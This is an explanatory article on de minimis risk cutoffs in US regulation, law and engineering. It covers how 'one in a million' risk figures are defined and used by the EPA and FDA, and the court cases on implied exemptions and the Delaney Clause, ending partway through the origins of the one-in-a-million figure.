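# De minimis risk standards in regulation, law and engineering

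## What is a de minimis risk, and what forms do the cutoffs take?

A de minimis risk is a risk that a decision-maker treats as too small to need regulation, control or further thought. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles", and lawyers still use it for matters too slight to deserve a court's time. In health and safety, it refers to a risk that escapes regulation because it is small, according to Whipple's *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*. The toxicology glossary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), under *risk de minimis*, gives the usual ceiling as a probability of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

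A cutoff is a low probability below which a decision procedure treats outcomes differently. Cutoffs are used in the regulation of food additives and air pollution, in building codes, in flood defence and in the licensing of nuclear reactors. Philosophers debate whether a rational person may ignore very small probabilities altogether. Whether regulators have long been doing so depends on what each probability measures and on what the decision-maker does once a risk falls below the cutoff, and a figure such as "one in a million" does not specify either by itself.

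### What a risk figure measures

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how likely the gas is to escape and how badly it would injure people nearby. De minimis figures usually hold severity fixed, at a death or a case of cancer, which lets regulators compare risks by probability alone.

Individual risk is the added chance of death or disease for one specified person. Population risk is the expected number of deaths or cases among everyone exposed. The same individual risk can produce very different population risks. In Whipple's example, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death leads to one expected death in a thousand years among 1,000 people, but 230 expected deaths every year among the 230 million people who then lived in the United States. Engineers also use societal risk, the chance of a single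 event that kills many people at once. Nicholls (2020), writing for chemical engineers, describes British criteria under which the acceptable frequency of an accident falls as its possible death toll rises.

The period matters too. Over a 70-year life, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk that falls evenly on every year comes to

(1 / 1,000,000) ÷ 70 ≈ 1.4 / 100,000,000,

or about 1.4 in 100 million a year. In the other direction, a yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 70 in a million over a lifetime, or roughly 1 in 14,000. (The exact formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^70, but for probabilities this small simple multiplication gives almost the same answer.) The IUPAC entry attaches no period to its ceiling, which leaves a seventyfold ambiguity. Comparisons between agencies go wrong in the same way. The legal scholar Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, translates one of the US Nuclear Regulatory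 Commission's safety goals into a yearly risk of prompt death of 1 in 2 million. That sounds stricter than a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer limit, yet over 70 years it comes to 35 in a million.

A limit on individual risk must also specify whose risk it covers. The nuclear goal concerns an average person living near a plant. Adler reports that for food additives, the US Food and Drug Administration considers someone who eats more of the additive than 90 percent of consumers do, while air pollution rules are based on the most exposed person. Applying the same numerical limit to the most exposed person instead of the average person can make it considerably stricter.

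Added risk differs from total risk. Suppose a man has a 1 percent chance of cancer without exposure to a toxin and a 1.01 percent chance with it. His total risk with exposure is 1.01 percent, and the toxin's added risk is 1 in 10,000. Regulators of chemicals normally quote the added risk from one source. Nicholls defines individual risk as a person's total risk from all hazards, so engineers must scale down the published British limits before applying them to a single accident scenario.

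A source-by-source figure leaves out the risk a person faces from other sources. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants From Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2025), a proposed rule for incinerators, boilers and kilns that burn hazardous waste, does not count risk from vehicles, natural sources or facilities outside the industry under review. The agency acknowledges that a person's total exposure may be important, but holds that the statute neither requires nor authorises standards based on it. Whipple uses drinking water to show why judging risks separately is uncomfortable. Each chemical in the water might pose a cancer risk of no more than 1 in 10 million a year, but there might be hundreds of such chemicals.

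In the same proposal, EPA (2025) estimated the highest added lifetime cancer risk from the industry's actual emissions at 9 in a million. About 540,000 people within 50 kilometres of a facility had an added risk of at least one in a million. The expected number of cancers was 0.07 a year, or one case in roughly 14 years. The agency calculated the annual figure by multiplying the lifetime risk in each census block by the number of residents, adding the results and dividing by 70.

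If all 540,000 people bore the maximum risk of 9 in a million, they would account for about 0.07 cases a year, which is the entire estimate. Nearly all of them must bear less than the maximum, so part of the expected harm, probably a large part, falls on people whose own risk is below one in a million.

### Adler's definition and the forms it covers

Many writers reserve the term "de minimis" for limits on individual risk. Under Adler's broader definition, a decision procedure contains a de minimis test if it requires the decision-maker to determine whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and if the answer affects the choice.

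"Outcome" here means any state of affairs, such as a particular person's death, a flood of a certain height, or the truth of a scientific model. The probability may be a frequency or a degree of belief, expressed as a number or a phrase such as "reasonably certain". It may be the probability of the outcome itself or the change in that probability due to exposure. Under the definition, the decision-maker must treat an outcome below the threshold differently in some way, but need not ignore it. Adler doubts that most such tests are justified, but the classification doesn't depend on that argument.

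The familiar cutoffs are limits on individual risk. In Adler's 2007 description of the US programme for abandoned waste sites, the EPA would not require a clean-up if a person with the highest reasonable exposure faced an added lifetime cancer risk below one in a million.

For substances that do not cause cancer, regulators have traditionally used safety factors instead. Toxicologists assumed that each person has a threshold dose below which the substance does no harm, but nobody can observe that threshold directly. The regulator therefore takes the highest dose at which test animals showed no adverse effect and divides it, typically by 100, to allow for differences between animals and humans and among humans. If that dose were 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The calculation includes no probability, but Adler still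 counts it as a de minimis test because the division lowers the chance of harm to a level that regulators describe in words, as "very low" or "reasonably certain not to occur". Only an infinite factor would guarantee safety, and the toxicologist Rodricks and colleagues, whom Adler quotes, call the factor of 100 "merely an accepted stopping point on a spectrum of possible safety factors".

Another form of cutoff excludes improbable scientific models. An analyst who is unsure how dose relates to disease can assign a probability to each candidate model and average the results. Infinitely many dose-response curves are possible, so in practice the analyst considers a handful and drops the rest as too improbable. Adler thinks anyone with a finite mind has to use some cutoff of this kind. It has the least official standing of the forms in the classification, because the leading US health and safety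 agencies have generally resisted averaging over models.

Extreme-event cutoffs determine how severe a natural hazard to protect against. An engineer designing a levee may be told to protect a town from the "100-year flood", the flood whose height has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. The engineer designs the levee to keep the town dry up to that height and does not plan for larger floods.

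Even then, the levee might give way in a smaller flood, or an obstruction in the channel might push the water over the top. Adler sets a separate cutoff for the acceptable probability that a structure fails in an event it should withstand. The US Army Corps of Engineers historically dealt with overtopping by adding three feet to the height of its levees, which made it very unlikely without anyone having to calculate the probability.

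The definition is broad enough to cover very different probabilities. A flood with a 1 percent yearly chance has about even odds of happening at least once in a 70-year life, while the cancer limit for waste sites is a lifetime chance of one in a million. These tests share a logical structure, but it would be a mistake to pool them as evidence about how small a probability has to be before people may disregard it.

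### What happens below the line

The simplest use of a cutoff is to exempt risks below it from regulation. In the bluntest procedure, the regulator bans whatever exceeds the cutoff, but more often it then examines costs and available technology. Whipple observes that exemption appeals to an agency that is legally required to regulate a whole class of substances but has too few staff to do it. A cutoff can also guide enforcement, as when a police officer lets a driver go for exceeding the speed limit by one mile an hour.

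A cutoff can instead trigger closer study, as in the EPA's check on pollutants that build up in food. According to the EPA, the agency first calculates the emission rate that would produce a cancer risk of one in a million in a hypothetical high-exposure case, with a lake or a farm close to the facility. A facility that emits less than this passes. If it emits more, analysts recalculate using local weather data and the real lakes within 50 kilometres, and they may refine the estimate in a third round. Failing the early rounds means only that the rough calculations did not rule out a problem.

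A cutoff used as a design target sets how much protection engineers must build. If the target is the 100-year flood, for example, they must build the levee high enough to hold it back. This is nearly the reverse of an exemption, because someone must spend money to bring the risk down to the cutoff.

Finally, a cutoff can remove an outcome from a calculation. Let *O* be an improbable outcome, *P* its probability under some policy, and *V* the value expected with or without it. An ordinary expected-value calculation scores the policy as

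*P* × *V*(with *O*) + (1 − *P*) × *V*(without *O*).

Under the kind of rule Adler describes, once *P* falls below the threshold, the analyst sets it to zero and the score becomes *V*(without *O*), regardless of how severe the outcome would be. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $1,000, and the same chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $1 million, but the rule counts both as zero. Of the four jobs, this one is closest to what philosophers call probability discounting, the view that a rational agent should, or may, treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero.

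A single decision can use the same number for different purposes. In its review of hazardous waste burners, EPA used one in a million as the trigger in the food-chain check and as the threshold for counting people at higher risk, but not as a limit. In the final rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants from Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026), EPA found the risks acceptable and added no controls to reduce them, although it had counted about 540,000 people at or above that threshold.

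### Why "one in a million" is usually a high estimate

The risk estimate that a US regulator compares with a cutoff is seldom a best guess. For an air pollutant, the EPA multiplies the concentration a person breathes by a "unit risk estimate", the added lifetime chance of cancer from each microgram of the pollutant per cubic metre of air. It deliberately sets several inputs high. For the hazardous waste burners, the EPA relied largely on emission tests that operators run under worst-case conditions, sometimes with extra pollutants in the feed, though it adjusted many results for normal gas flow. It also assumed that the burners run every hour of the year and that residents breathe the outdoor air of their own census block 24 hours a day for 70 years, which hardly anyone does.

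The unit risk estimate is also an upper bound. Evidence that a substance causes cancer generally comes from doses far above those in ordinary life, so assessors have to extrapolate to lower doses. Under EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), they assume a straight-line relation between dose and risk at low doses when they do not know enough about how the substance causes cancer. If there is a safe threshold, the true risk at low doses may be zero.

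If an analyst overstates each of three factors fivefold, their product is 125 times too large. Changing even one assumption can greatly change the result. When EPA assumed that the burners emitted as much as the existing rules allow, instead of using their actual emissions, the maximum risk rose from 9 to 100 in a million, and the number of people with a risk of at least one in a million rose from 540,000 to 12.1 million.

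This bias makes sense for screening, because if a risk stays below the cutoff even under pessimistic assumptions, the regulator can set it aside with little effort and some confidence. The EPA guidelines allow worst-case assumptions for this kind of screening, but advise that fuller assessments supporting significant decisions also give central estimates where practicable.

These risk estimates tend to be too high, by an unknown amount that differs from one substance to the next, but the true risk could sometimes exceed them. Teaching material from the Open University describes a one-in-a-million estimate as an upper bound that the actual risk is quite unlikely to exceed. EPA is more guarded, saying that the true risk could be as low as zero but could be greater than the estimate in some circumstances. For instance, pollutants without a usable toxicity value are left out of the total, and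 the agency expects its model of how pollution spreads to be unbiased on average rather than to overestimate. The EPA guidelines add that standard animal tests begin when the animals are already several weeks old, which can understate the risk from exposure early in life.

That unevenness is a large part of the case against deliberate overestimates. Whipple argues that they misdirect money and can do harm when people avoid an uncertain risk by taking on a known one. Regulators who suspect the figures are inflated also start to adjust for this privately, which makes their decisions harder to predict.

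The argument has recently reached presidential policy. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order of May 2025, tells federal agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent. On Adler's definition, this is a de minimis test because it sets a verbal cutoff for assumptions. Its exceptions are broad, and the EPA's cancer estimates have so far survived it. The November 2025 proposal still assumed 70 years of continuous exposure, and in June 2026 the EPA adopted the conclusions of that risk review as proposed.

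## When may an agency or court ignore a tiny risk that the statute does not exempt?

Many health and environmental statutes contain no exemption for small risks. They may require an agency to act on "any" increase in pollution, for example, or on every additive that causes cancer. An agency that wants to exempt trivial cases needs a legal ground, which in the United States is usually the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*.

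In 1968 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to national regulations, remarked that the de minimis maxim, meant to save the courts' time, could sensibly apply to regulatory programmes too. Congress sometimes writes the phrase into a statute. A 1981 law let the EPA give steel companies more time to meet clean-air deadlines if their past violations were "de minimis". The Department of Justice, in *Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act of 1981* (1981), took the phrase in its ordinary sense of "negligible". Cases are harder when the statute has no such wording.

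### How the maxim became a power of agencies

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979). The Clean Air Act required permits for new "major emitting facilities" in areas with clean air. For the listed industries, "major" meant at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The EPA counted what a plant would emit without pollution controls, which would have made the heating plant of a large high school a major facility. But it excused plants from most of the review if they would emit less than 50 tons with their controls running. The EPA expected about 2,400 applications from such plants and argued that the cost of reviewing them would far outweigh a "relatively insignificant" cut in pollution.

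The court rejected both the count and the exemption. Judge Harold Leventhal then explained when an agency may create an exemption that the statute does not contain. It may do so out of administrative necessity, but it must prove that it lacks the staff, money or time to carry out the whole task, and a forecast of difficulty is not enough. Leventhal added that, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency probably also has implied authority to exempt cases in which regulation would bring "a gain of trivial or no value".

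This authority is meant to keep the agency from spending effort on trivial matters and to prevent a literal reading of the statute from producing absurd or futile results. Leventhal describes it as a tool for carrying out what Congress designed, not permission to depart from that design.

The main limit is that an agency cannot use the power merely because costs exceed benefits. The test is the absolute size of the benefit. Suppose a filter would remove 40 tons of soot a year at a cost of $50 million. Since 40 tons is a real reduction, the agency could not waive the filter because of its cost unless the statute allowed that. If the filter would remove only a few grams, the agency could probably waive it. Leventhal did not define "trivial" but left it to the circumstances of each case and put the burden of proof on the agency.

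Strictly speaking, this passage was only advice, because the court had already ruled that emissions must be counted after controls. Under that ruling, no plant below 50 tons could be "major", and Leventhal acknowledged that the dispute over the exemption had become academic. Later judges have still treated the passage as the governing test. In 1996, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the same court let the agency exempt small federal projects from a rule covering "any activity", because projects below the chosen tonnages could not threaten a state's plan for cleaner air. In 2013, in *Sierra Club v. EPA*, it struck down an EPA exemption from air monitoring because Congress had plainly required the monitoring. All three cases concerned quantities of pollution, so none had to decide whether a low probability of grave harm can be dismissed as trivial in the same way.

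Leventhal came closer to that question in the D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), which concerned unbreakable plastic drink bottles. Under food law, a substance is a "food additive" if its maker can reasonably expect it to become a component of food and experts do not generally recognise it as safe. Food additives need proof of safety. The bottles contained traces of acrylonitrile, a chemical that had harmed laboratory animals. Tests able to detect 10 parts per billion found none in liquid from the newest bottle, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inferred from bottles with more residue that some must be getting into the liquid. At one point the FDA commissioner said that any migration was enough.

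Any two substances in contact will diffuse into each other to some extent, according to the second law of thermodynamics. If any amount of migration made a container a food additive, practically every bottle, pan and wrapper would be one. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the definition could in theory cover "a single molecule", but held that the commissioner had to find, with fair confidence, that more than an insignificant amount was entering the food. He could disregard migration so slight that it raised no health concern, even allowing a wide margin of safety. The court sent the case back for reconsideration, partly because newer instruments could detect 0.1 parts per billion, a hundredth of the previous detection limit.

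*Monsanto* also left the FDA to choose whether to use this power. The agency must give its reasons for exempting a substance that meets the literal definition, but if it applies the definition literally, it needs only to show that the substance meets it. A company that challenges a refusal to exempt its substance will almost always lose.

### When the agency must first find a significant risk

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court went further and read into a statute a minimum level of risk below which the agency had no power to regulate. The Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, arose when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA had no estimate of how many cases occurred at 10 parts per million, but reasoned that it should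 set the lowest feasible limit because no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, rejected this. The statute defined a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", and "safe", he wrote, "is not the equivalent of 'risk-free'". People drive cars and breathe city air without thinking of either as unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show, before issuing a standard, that existing conditions more likely than not posed a significant risk. Stevens pointed out that the agency already ignored some risks. It did not require monitoring or medical examinations where exposure was below 0.5 parts per million, although on its own theory some workers there were still in danger.

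OSHA was to decide in the first instance which risks were significant, but Stevens gave two examples to mark the range. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water "clearly could not be considered significant". If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly inhaling gasoline vapour containing 2 percent benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Only three of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion, but OSHA has since used a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as a benchmark.

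The examples are less far apart than they look, because the first is the risk from a single drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is

128,000 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1 / 7,800.

Read literally, the passage implies that the risk Stevens called clearly insignificant adds up over a lifetime to about an eighth of the risk he thought a reasonable person might act on. He probably didn't intend this, but it makes the passage a poor source for a numerical cutoff.

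In the evidence before the Court, an industry witness estimated that benzene exposure under the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is about 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or roughly 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half of one in a thousand. OSHA might well have been able to find even that risk significant, but it lost because it had never made that finding. It later did a quantitative risk assessment and adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987.

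The plurality allowed OSHA to act without scientific certainty. The agency could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientific opinion supported, even if doing so risked too much protection.

### The Delaney Clause

The best-known example of a rigid statute is the Delaney Clause, which Congress enacted for food additives in 1958 and for colour additives in 1960. A third version covers animal drugs. Under the 1958 text, no additive "found to induce cancer" in people or animals can be considered safe. The clause does not let regulators consider the dose, the size of the risk or the benefits. Its namesake, Representative James Delaney of New York, was reacting to the FDA's decision to allow small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He told Congress that the decision had opened a door that should be "slammed shut and locked", according to the Ninth Circuit's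 *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

The scientific premise was that nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, told Congress in 1960 that he could not ask for discretion to set safe levels because there was no reliable basis for exercising it. Scientists could use their full judgement in deciding whether a substance caused cancer in test animals, but not in setting a safe dose for one that did. He said he would ask for that authority if scientists later found a sound way to set tolerances.

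Flemming also argued that because people already face many carcinogens they cannot avoid, it was even more important not to add others on purpose. Defenders of de minimis exemptions often conclude from the same fact that one more small risk hardly matters.

The lack of a safe threshold does not by itself justify a ban. If risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, even a very small dose carries some risk, but that risk is very small. In 1960 regulators had no accepted way to estimate how small. By the 1980s they routinely made such estimates, and the FDA began to look for ways to use them.

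Congress had already loosened the clause once. Farmers gave their livestock diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogenic drug that passes quickly out of the animal. In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogens in animal feed if they do not harm the animals and if a government-approved method can find "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs. Under this exception, the DES proviso, legality depends on what the method can detect.

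The FDA turned the "no residue" rule into something closer to a risk limit. It calculated the concentration that would pose no significant cancer risk to people, adjusted it for how much of each food they eat, and treated anything below the resulting level as "no residue". The Department of Justice's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) accepted that the FDA could approve a test just sensitive enough to detect a significant risk, and did not have to replace it whenever a better one came along. But if the approved test detected a residue, the agency could not call it "no residue", however harmless it seemed. The same trace of a carcinogen in meat could therefore be legal or illegal depending on which test the FDA had approved.

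Some members of Congress foresaw this. According to the Department of Justice, Representative Leonor Sullivan recalled during the 1962 debate that the government had once spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market after the discovery of a residue that earlier tests had missed. Her amendment to delete the proviso failed.

A dispute over carbadox, a drug for intestinal disease in pigs, shows how much now depends on the choice of test. The FDA withdrew its approval of the method used to check pork for carcinogenic residues, and without an approved method the drug cannot qualify for the proviso. The manufacturer, Phibro, sued, but a federal court dismissed the case as premature because the agency had not yet withdrawn its approval of the drug itself (Koblitz, Snow and colleagues, 2024, *From the Porcine to the Ridiculous to the Court of Appeals*). In November 2025, twenty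 years after the FDA first told the company that its test was inadequate, a coalition that included the Consumer Federation of America was still urging the agency to ban carbadox.

The FDA also limited the clause through its "constituents" policy, which holds that the clause applies only to the additive as a whole. A dye may contain a trace of a carcinogenic impurity yet cause no cancer when laboratories test the whole dye. Under the policy, the FDA can then judge the impurity by the ordinary safety standard and accept a very small risk. In *Scott v. FDA* (1984), a case about the dye Green No. 5, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed. The policy fits the words of the statute, but it fits less well with Flemming's premise that no dose of a carcinogen is safe, which would also apply to a trace inside a dye.

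### Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for external cosmetics although it had found that each caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It admitted that a strictly literal reading of the Delaney Clause would forbid both approvals, and that in the past it would probably have refused Orange No. 17 without further discussion. It now claimed an inherent power to exempt lifetime risks below one in a million. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in the D.C. Circuit in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987).

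Judge Stephen Williams accepted the estimates for the sake of argument and agreed that the risks were trivial. He borrowed a comparison from the cosmetics industry. Eating one peanut every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of liver cancer if the peanut contains the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural mould poison. Spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver instead of Washington carries the same risk, because Denver's altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation. The estimated risk from Red No. 19 was one-ninth as large, equivalent to eating one peanut about every six years, and the risk from Orange No. 17 was 19,000 times smaller, equivalent to one about every 13,000 years.

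These comparisons describe the risk to one user. The Department of Justice's *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), a brief to the Supreme Court, went further and asserted that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from the dyes. The estimate for Orange No. 17 easily supports this, because even if all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had faced the worst-case risk, the expected number of cases over their lifetimes would have been about 0.01. The same calculation for Red No. 19 gives about 27 cases, so the claim about that dye depends on the government's other argument, that the panel had made a worst-case assumption at every step and greatly overstated the risk.

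Williams also thought a strict ban might make people less safe. The Delaney Clause covers only carcinogens, and the FDA may approve other toxic dyes that carry some risk. If the FDA has to ban a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million, manufacturers may switch to a toxic but noncarcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 10 million, which would double the danger to the public. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress in 1960.

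Even so, the court ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause has no de minimis exception. Its wording is nearly automatic, since a dye "shall be deemed unsafe" once the FDA finds that it induces cancer in animals. The neighbouring paragraph, which covers all other hazards, requires the agency to weigh probable exposure, cumulative effects and other factors, so Congress evidently knew how to grant discretion.

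The bill's history supported the same reading. Scientists had proposed to the House committee that the secretary be allowed to approve a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts judged it probably harmless. This was very nearly the power the FDA was now claiming, and the committee had rejected it, reasoning that it would weaken the clause.

The FDA and the cosmetics industry replied that Congress had rejected safe doses based on an assumed threshold, and that an exemption for a measured but tiny risk rests on a different theory. Williams agreed that the two differ, but thought the difference hurt the agency's case, because if Congress would not permit a dose that scientists believed to carry no risk, it could hardly have meant to permit one with a small but real risk.

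The FDA could not justify the exemption as a way to save resources either, because showing that the risks were trivial had taken elaborate animal tests and a full risk assessment, more work than a ban would have required. Nor did Williams think the exemption was needed to avoid an absurd result. He found the rule harsh but understandable, because cancer alarmed the public and Congress saw little value in dyes, which Delaney had said offered nothing except "so-called eye appeal". Congress could also revisit the rule if the science changed. Williams suggested that the moment to do so "may well have arrived", but held that only Congress could make the change.

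While the case was under way, the FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, so a dye that posed only a trivial risk to people did not legally "induce cancer" even if it gave rats tumours. At the time, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the D.C. Circuit found no ambiguity here. The agency was trying to use the small human risk to deny what its own animal tests had shown.

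The ruling covered only colours. Williams left open whether the FDA might still exempt a substance that posed a trivial risk in food by finding, as in *Monsanto*, that it was not a "food additive" in the first place.

### Pesticides and the 1996 reform

The EPA, which sets limits for pesticides in food, was trying the same approach. On raw crops, the agency could weigh risks against benefits and allow a carcinogenic pesticide up to a set level. Processed food could lawfully contain the same residue if its concentration stayed within the raw-crop limit. If processing such as drying or milling pushed the concentration above that limit, the pesticide became a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied, so a residue that was legal on tomatoes could make tomato paste illegal.

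In 1988 the EPA announced that it would tolerate these higher concentrations where the cancer risk was negligible. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), it defined negligible as no more than one in a million after 70 years of exposure. It therefore refused to revoke its rules for four pesticides, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, whose permitted uses ranged from raisins to peppermint oil. The State of California, Public Citizen, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and others had petitioned for the revocation, according to the EPA in the Federal Register (1996).

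The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the EPA's decision aside. It found that the reasoning of *Public Citizen* applied equally to food additives, and noted that agencies had enforced the clause literally for thirty years while Congress repeatedly re-enacted it. The EPA objected that Congress had never meant to treat pesticides so strictly, but the judges answered that a pesticide, Aramite, had prompted the clause.

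The agency's best argument came from the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987). Whether a pesticide concentrates during processing has little to do with how dangerous it is, so the law could ban a pesticide with a tiny risk because it concentrates in raisins and allow a more dangerous one because it does not. The report called this the "Delaney paradox". The court did not dispute the argument but said that changing the scheme was a job for Congress.

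The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might now have to be withdrawn, and that the agency's former head had warned that more harmful products could replace them. Fresh produce might also have been affected, because under an existing EPA policy described by the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, a pesticide that could not lawfully be used in a processed food would lose its approval for the raw crop too.

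The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the definition of food additives, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. It set a single standard for residues in raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". This standard accepts some risk, which the old ban did not. The EPA must judge it on a person's combined exposure to the pesticide from food, water and household use, whereas the usual estimate considers each source separately. Congress left the clause unchanged for other food additives, colours and animal drugs.

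### Red No. 3

The status of Red No. 3, a dye in the background of *Public Citizen*, took nearly four more decades to resolve. The dye colours sweets and cake icing bright cherry red. In 1987 it had only provisional approval for some uses. Studies had linked it to tumours in rats, but the FDA wanted time to examine whether it caused them indirectly, by disturbing the thyroid gland. If so, there might be a dose with no effect. The judges expressed no opinion on whether the clause would apply to a cancer caused this way.

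In 1990 the FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics and from drugs applied to the skin, but left it legal in food and oral medicines. In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, and 23 other petitioners asked the agency to ban it completely, according to CSPI's *FDA moves to eliminate carcinogenic Red 3 from foods*.

On 15 January 2025 the FDA agreed to revoke its approval of the dye "as a matter of law", because the Delaney Clause covers cancer in animals. According to the FDA (2025), the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans, people typically consume far less of it than the rats did, and the available evidence does not support claims that it puts people at risk. It gave food makers until 15 January 2027 to remove the dye and makers of swallowed medicines until 18 January 2028. The FDA had revoked its approval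 of certain synthetic flavourings under the same clause in 2018.

The government had calculated a small human risk for the cosmetic dyes of 1987. With Red No. 3, the FDA saw no good evidence of any human risk but still considered itself bound to act. A risk assessment could not have changed the outcome, because the finding in rats was enough.

### Implied exemptions after *Chevron*

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they may not defer to it simply because the text is ambiguous.

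This matters for exemptions because agencies can defend them in two ways. An agency can argue that the statute's wording is unclear and, on the agency's reading, never covered the small cases. The FDA argued this about "induce cancer". *Loper Bright* makes this argument harder to win, since a reasonable reading no longer prevails unless the court thinks it is the best one. An agency can also concede that the wording covers the small cases and rely on the implied power to exempt them recognised in *Alabama Power*. That power should survive *Loper Bright*, because it predates *Chevron* by five years and never depended on ambiguity.

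It also has support from the Supreme Court. In *Wisconsin Department of Revenue v. William Wrigley, Jr., Co.* (1992), a tax case, Justice Antonin Scalia treated the maxim as a background principle that applies to every statute unless there is some sign to the contrary. But in *Sandifer v. United States Steel* (2014), a case about the minutes that workers spend putting on protective gear, he doubted that the maxim could apply to a law that was "all about trifles". The same could be said of the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed precisely to keep out small amounts.

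After *Loper Bright*, courts will probably look harder at whether Congress was "extraordinarily rigid", because that is a question about the meaning of a statute. Whether a particular risk is trivial is largely a question of fact and policy, on which agencies keep much of their old latitude. Congress can also still expressly delegate a choice to an agency. In 1995 the Department of Justice relied on *Chevron* when it concluded that the FDA could choose how sensitive a residue test to approve. That discretion would probably stand even without *Chevron*, because the DES proviso itself refers to methods "prescribed or approved by the Secretary".

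The change makes little difference for food dyes. The D.C. Circuit refused the FDA an exemption even when judges were willing to defer to agencies, and an agency that wanted one now would have to ask Congress.

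## Where did one in a million come from, and how does the EPA use it?

The FDA's exemption for dyes and the EPA's for pesticides both used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The FDA first adopted that figure for residues of carcinogenic drugs in meat, milk and eggs. Until then it had set limits by what chemists could detect. Rodricks (2019), who worked on aflatoxin in peanuts at the agency, recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* that the FDA allowed 30 micrograms per kilogram of food and later 20, the lowest levels it thought laboratories could detect. By 1972 they could detect 2, and a limit that low would have condemned a very large part of some harvests. Setting limits this way could also permit more of a strong carcinogen than of a weak one if the strong one was harder to detect.

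### From 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million

Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller were found in cranberries, and the scare nearly ruined the growers. The health secretary asked the National Cancer Institute which doses of a carcinogen were safe. In 1961, two of its scientists, Nathan Mantel and William Bryan, published a method for estimating the risk. They fitted a curve to the tumour rates in animals at high doses, then extended it down to a dose at which the risk would be far too small to observe. To illustrate the method, they defined "virtually safe" as a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million. Kelly (1991) reports in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* that when Mantel was later asked how he had chosen the number, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat".

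In a proposal in the Federal Register (1973), the FDA adopted the method and used the number as an example. It called the result "an arbitrary but conservative level of maximum exposure". The proposal concerned how sensitive a test for drug residues had to be, and the FDA planned to adjust the required sensitivity for how people eat and how farmers use a drug. For instance, if a disease struck at most 10 percent of animals, the FDA would put a consumer's chance of constant exposure to the drug at no more than one in ten. A residue with a risk of 1 in 10 million under constant exposure would then meet a target of 1 in 100 million.

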